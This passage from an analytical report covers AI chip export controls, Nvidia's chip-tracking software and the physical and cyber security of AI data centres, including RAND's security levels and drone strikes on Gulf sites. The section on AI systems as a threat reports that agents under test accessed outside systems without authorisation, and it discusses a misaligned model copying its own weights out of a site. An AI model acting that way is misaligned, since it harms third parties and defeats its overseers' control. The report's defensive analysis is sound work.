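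Congress seems likely to pass the bill, though the final wording could still change. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leading lawmaker to agree to include it in the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the three bills had changed little during the negotiations, but that Congress had yet to publish or pass the combined package. Support grew in November after reports about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive drew attention to Nvidia's handling of exports.

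The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this". His account comes from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review.

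The software Nvidia demonstrated in 2025 makes Foster's account believable, although he has an interest in giving it, he has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia, the largest supplier, has already shown that the method works, so it is hard to argue that it is infeasible. A better objection is that the demonstration used willing customers, so it did not test whether the system would catch a smuggler trying to evade it.

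The bill's wording also weakens the industry's complaint. The bill requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. If Commerce decided that location signals were not ready, it could use inspections instead and still meet the deadline.

The March text lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of the acceptable mechanisms. Rehman objects that a company with advance notice could move anything incriminating before the visit, and argues for adding random or very short-notice inspections to scheduled ones, as nuclear inspectors do. The word "periodic" allows surprise visits but does not require them, so the value of the inspections would depend on the rules that Commerce writes.

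### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia is introducing its own checks before the law requires them. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can identify each chip and report its location when US officials audit the site. Nvidia will also inspect some customers' hardware in person after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

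A condition of sale is a big improvement on optional software, which a smuggler would not install. It also gives Nvidia leverage, since a neocloud that loses its supply of new chips will soon lose its customers. But Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer that refuses the software or switches it off. It is too early to know how strictly the company will apply the condition, which it announced three days before Huang appeared before a Senate committee.

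Fleet Intelligence so far runs on just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count. Many of the rest are in American data centres, where diversion is less of a worry, or come from other manufacturers. Still, Nvidia would have to extend the software to many more overseas sites before a chip's absence from its records was much evidence of diversion.

### Who does the checking

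BIS would have to enforce all of this as well as the November 2026 rule, under which it already has to review monthly supplier reports and licences for five more countries. It can also expect a rush of applications before the rule's February deadline for existing data centres.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the staff that inspections alone would take. Richardson and colleagues found 775 computing projects outside the United States, a count that includes planned sites and stops in 2024. Suppose that BIS visited each of them once a year, and that a visit took two officers a week, including travel and records:

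- 775 visits × 2 officer-weeks = 1,550 officer-weeks a year
- 1,550 ÷ 45 working weeks ≈ 34 full-time officers

Random inspections would need fewer people. If BIS visited a randomly chosen tenth of the sites each quarter, it would make 310 visits a year and need about 14 officers. A site that broke the rules for two years would then have a 57% chance of at least one surprise visit. Inspectors could raise that chance by visiting suspicious sites more often.

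Neither number sounds impossible for a national government, but BIS also has to check machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else under export control. Its agents usually also need the host country's cooperation, which they had in Singapore. A visit is only the start of a case, and the investigation of Megaspeed, a single company, is already in its third year.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS has not published the evidence behind its choice of the five countries or explained how it will measure success. A better measure than the fines and indictments officials like to quote would be the share of exported chips that random inspections find where they should be.

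To calculate that share, inspectors need to know where each chip is supposed to be. Public sources are not enough, since Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the world's frontier chips to specific buildings. Suppliers have better records, at least of the first buyer. The March text of the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a central record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip.

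## Are the sites themselves secure?

Large AI sites bring chips, models and research together in a few buildings, which makes them worth attacking. A central record of every advanced chip's location would help export officials, but it would be just as useful to a spy or someone planning a missile strike. Someone could steal the weights of a model trained at a site or damage the site, and the AI systems running inside could also do harm. A good defence against one of these dangers can make another worse.

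### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight theft use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff from frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to help steal a model, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could manage each. It defined five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

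| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded buildings, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
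| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while in use, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND considered SL5 impossible to reach in 2024 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

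The top of the scale is much less certain than the bottom. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also argued about limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes:

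- If the hardware lets out 10 gigabytes a day, copying the weights takes 200 days.
- A public service that writes 100 billion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, sends out 400 gigabytes. A limit loose enough for that traffic would let the weights out in five days.

The measure therefore works far better at a site for internal research than at one that serves the public.

### The levels developers have reached

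Anthropic began applying its "ASL-3" protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Despite the similar name, ASL-3 belongs to Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. Shortly before it had to meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders the standard covers. Its February 2026 policy recommends RAND's SL4 for the whole industry but does not commit Anthropic to it, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, but it argues that a company that adopted such costly measures alone might fall behind.

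Google DeepMind set a lower target in April 2026. Its rules for models that people could misuse now call for "Security Level 2+", RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of these rules, calls the stricter standard an improvement but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

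*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to state hackers. Google DeepMind's target suggests that this estimate may be too high. The article also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident shows that guarding a building does little to stop people who use a supplier's login.

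The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from frontier companies, wants to make the top security level possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 leading experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Developers would keep weights in "enclaves", closed-off parts of a network that has no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy a single facility, and staff would carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks. According to the draft, these restrictions may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites.

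Chipmakers do not currently design commercial AI chips to withstand physical attack, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection. New security features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to press chipmakers for them while designs can still be changed.

Even a perfectly secure site protects only what stays inside it. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart said that some researchers still kept model weights on their laptops. Research methods are harder to contain than weights because an employee can reveal a method in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such methods and proposes a separate set of five security levels for them.

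### The missing standard for high-security data centres

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers", according to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the standards agency NIST were to lead the work with industry. Eleven months later, American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) found that the agencies had not yet produced any standards.

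A partial draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), followed in July 2026. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides the computing environment into four zones, for computation, storage, user access and management, and identifies the main threats. It does not cover the building and its perimeter, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain or the staff. A framework for the whole site was still in progress. Private companies do not have to follow the draft.

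The agenda of a July workshop held by NIST (2026) listed at least three efforts to write security standards: a RAND standard for SL3, the Task Force's draft for SL5 and a framework from CAISI. Until one of these is finished, Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* advises operators to start from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and document where AI hardware needs extra controls. It notes that, except at classified sites, data centre standards rarely deal properly with the electromagnetic signals computers give off, which a state spy might exploit.

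Without a standard, a government that offers land or faster permits in return for "high security" has no agreed way to check whether a site provides it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed this exchange for its Special Compute Zones. IFP has since published a proposal for a national sprint to reach SL5, written by researchers who worked on RAND's 2024 report.

### The strikes on the Gulf's data centres

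Early on 1 March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. Two days later, Tom's Hardware could not say whether the Iranians had aimed at Amazon (*Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards later said they had struck a Bahrain site because it "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military", EnterpriseAM reported.

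Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions. Most of those in Bahrain had done so by April, when damage to a second group of data centres there made the whole region unavailable.

Also in April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI. The video showed a map of the supposed location with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has targeted during the war.

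On 11 September Reuters reported that the Emirati authorities were revising plans for the entire 5-gigawatt campus, citing six people familiar with the matter. Four of them said the plan would probably change from a single 26-square-kilometre site to a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead with some added protection from air attack.

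G42 said that work was "progressing as planned" and that it was continuously reviewing the project's details for security and resilience. Its statement is consistent with the sources, since the first phase could proceed on schedule while planners redesigned the rest. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had not signed a lease at the campus well over a year after the announcement.

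Four days after the Reuters report, Amazon said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the UAE (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers permanently lost data. Amazon was replacing equipment in the UAE, but for Bahrain it promised only a further update in early 2027.

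Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres kept apart so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. The company said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". This design works well when failures are independent. If each of two zones had a 1% chance of burning down in a year, both would burn in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But an enemy can choose to hit both, so customers need a copy somewhere the enemy is unlikely to reach.

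A government that built its own data centre to avoid depending on foreigners may have nowhere else to run its services. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that a cloud company can shift work to its sites abroad, but a state running its own public services cannot do so easily. Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of its core databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which local officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. No Gulf state has a similar arrangement yet. To get one, it would have to find a host country willing to store data that the host cannot inspect.

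### The cost of spreading out

Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the campus's budget or schedule. Figures from elsewhere give a rough idea. Security consultants estimate that advanced protection can add up to 5% to construction costs, and the Carnegie model puts the cost of a year's delay at $550 million for a 100-megawatt site in the United States. Applied to the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, which costs $30 billion:

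- 5% of $30 billion = $1.5 billion for protection
- 10 × $550 million = $5.5 billion for one year's delay

On these assumptions, five months of delay would cost more than the protection. The protection estimate probably leaves out missile interceptors, and it may be too high if the $30 billion includes chips. The delay estimate is based on the assumptions that delay costs as much in Abu Dhabi as in the United States and that this cost rises in proportion to a site's size.

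Dispersing a data centre across several smaller sites needn't cause delay, because they can be built at the same time and some may open sooner than a single large one. But each site needs its own land, power lines, cooling and guards, and air defences have to cover more places. Building underground protects the chips better than the power and cooling equipment, because a gigawatt site still has to bring in power and release its heat at the surface. Full duplication is far more expensive, because it means buying a second set of AI chips and keeping it in reserve.

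An operator can easily divide inference among several sites, but dispersal would reduce the campus's value for frontier training, which needs fast connections between chips. Dispersal also conflicts with the SL5 draft, which would keep each set of the most valuable weights in one facility, so making weights harder to steal can make the site easier to destroy.

Data centres far from any war also have weak points. The American Security Project reports attacks with homemade explosives on generators and other outdoor equipment. US officials have also found Chinese state-backed hackers in American power and water networks, with access that could let them disrupt supplies in a conflict over Taiwan. The project estimates that AI data centres need at least $2 billion in extra physical and cyber defences by 2030, which is very little compared with what companies pay for the buildings and chips.

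### Does a bid for dominance invite sabotage?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals will attack AI projects they fear. Their reasoning runs:

1. If one state gained overwhelming superiority through AI, its rivals could lose their security. They could also suffer if it lost control of the system.
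2. A rival that sees this coming has strong reasons to stop it.
3. It has the means, from covert interference with a project to open strikes on data centres.
4. Each power knows this, so none can safely make a bid for dominance.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and believe it already describes relations between the major AI powers. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build the largest data centres away from cities and accept some inspection.

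If they are right, the case for building at home to stay ahead undermines itself once the lead is large enough to frighten China. Hardening a site could then look like preparation for a bid for dominance, much as a missile shield can look like preparation for a first strike.

The nuclear comparison has a serious weakness, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, while deterring an AI project requires a state to act before its rival crosses a line that nobody has defined. A government with only satellite images might attack a harmless project, or miss a dangerous one in an ordinary-looking building.

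A strike on American or Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers, so each side might also doubt that the other would dare to carry one out. Covert sabotage is less risky, but the damage is easier to repair, and a project that has copied its weights and kept its staff can resume elsewhere. Supporters can answer that even a delay may be enough to make a rival negotiate, and that a state that expected to lose everything might accept the risk of war.

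The Gulf strikes lend limited support to the theory of deterrence by sabotage. They showed that cheap drones can put data centres out of service for months and that a state will use them. But Iran was already at war, it hit commercial cloud sites in third countries, and nothing suggests that it wanted to stop a frontier training run. The Emiratis have not given up their plans, and they are considering ways to make the next attack less effective. If the great powers do the same, sabotage will become a weaker deterrent.

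Military customers may make a data centre a target even if nobody there is seeking dominance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. An enemy that knows a company works for the Pentagon may treat any of its data centres as a target, including those that do no military work.

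### When the AI systems are the threat

Fences, guards and encryption mostly serve to keep people out. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. The most serious case was the July break-in at Hugging Face, and both companies later paused some of their work. The agents began inside the developers' own computing environments, with legitimate access to chips and software that an outside attacker would have had to steal.

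Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider threat. Many protections against spies also help against such a model. A network without outside connections stops an agent from getting out as well as a hacker from getting in, and strict limits on outgoing data would slow a model that tried to copy its own weights. They also propose confining experiments run by AI models to areas separate from the weights. Their draft does not yet include any measures designed specifically for misaligned AI.

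Site rules would need to go further than rules written for human thieves:

- Developers should test agents on isolated systems, and independent staff should confirm the isolation before a test begins.
- The agent under test should have no way to change its own permissions or the records of what it does.
- Staff on duty should have the authority and the means to stop a test at once.
- The contract between a developer and its cloud provider should settle who watches for unauthorised activity and who warns the victims.

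These rules make agents less useful, because a fully isolated agent cannot do much of the work that involves browsing, running software and using other companies' services, which is largely what agents are useful for. Developers could isolate new models first and open connections one at a time as evidence of safe behaviour builds up, but each week of delay would set back a company racing its competitors.

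### What operators must do by law

American law has no general security standard for AI data centres. The government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with a federal agency in charge, and data centres are not one of them. The American Security Project wants Congress to add them as the seventeenth. It points out that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre, although cloud services that host federal systems must meet physical security requirements.

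Existing federal duties mainly concern foreign influence. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists export controls, government review of foreign investment and of property deals near sensitive sites, and a Justice Department programme that restricts access to sensitive data from countries of concern. It also gives sensible advice on tracing where cooling and power controls come from, but following it is mostly voluntary. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

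The EU's NIS2 Directive is broader. It requires medium-sized and large companies that provide data centre services to manage cyber and physical risks, and to give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. It excludes data centres that a company runs only for itself. The AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring protection for systemic-risk models and their hardware, though neither law mentions RAND's levels.

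Britain named data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gives operators government support in a crisis but no new duties. Cloud providers already had security and reporting duties under 2018 regulations. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would cover data centres of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more for sites a company uses only for itself. Its main duties would apply only after further regulations.

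| Place | Binding rules | Advice or voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls, foreign investment review, limits on access to sensitive data, security rules for federal cloud services | NIST's draft, RAND's levels, the SL5 draft, the White House accord |
| European Union | NIS2 for data centre and cloud providers, AI Act for developers of systemic-risk models | RAND's levels |
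| United Kingdom | 2018 regulations for cloud providers | Government guidance for data centres until new duties apply |

None of these laws requires an operator to prove that it could stop a state's hackers or survive a drone attack. RAND describes several ways to make AI security standards binding. A government could require developers of high-risk models to meet them, or buy AI only from developers that do. An industry consortium could certify its members. Making security a condition of federal contracts would probably be quickest in the United States, since agencies already do this for cloud services. But it would not bind developers that can do without government customers.
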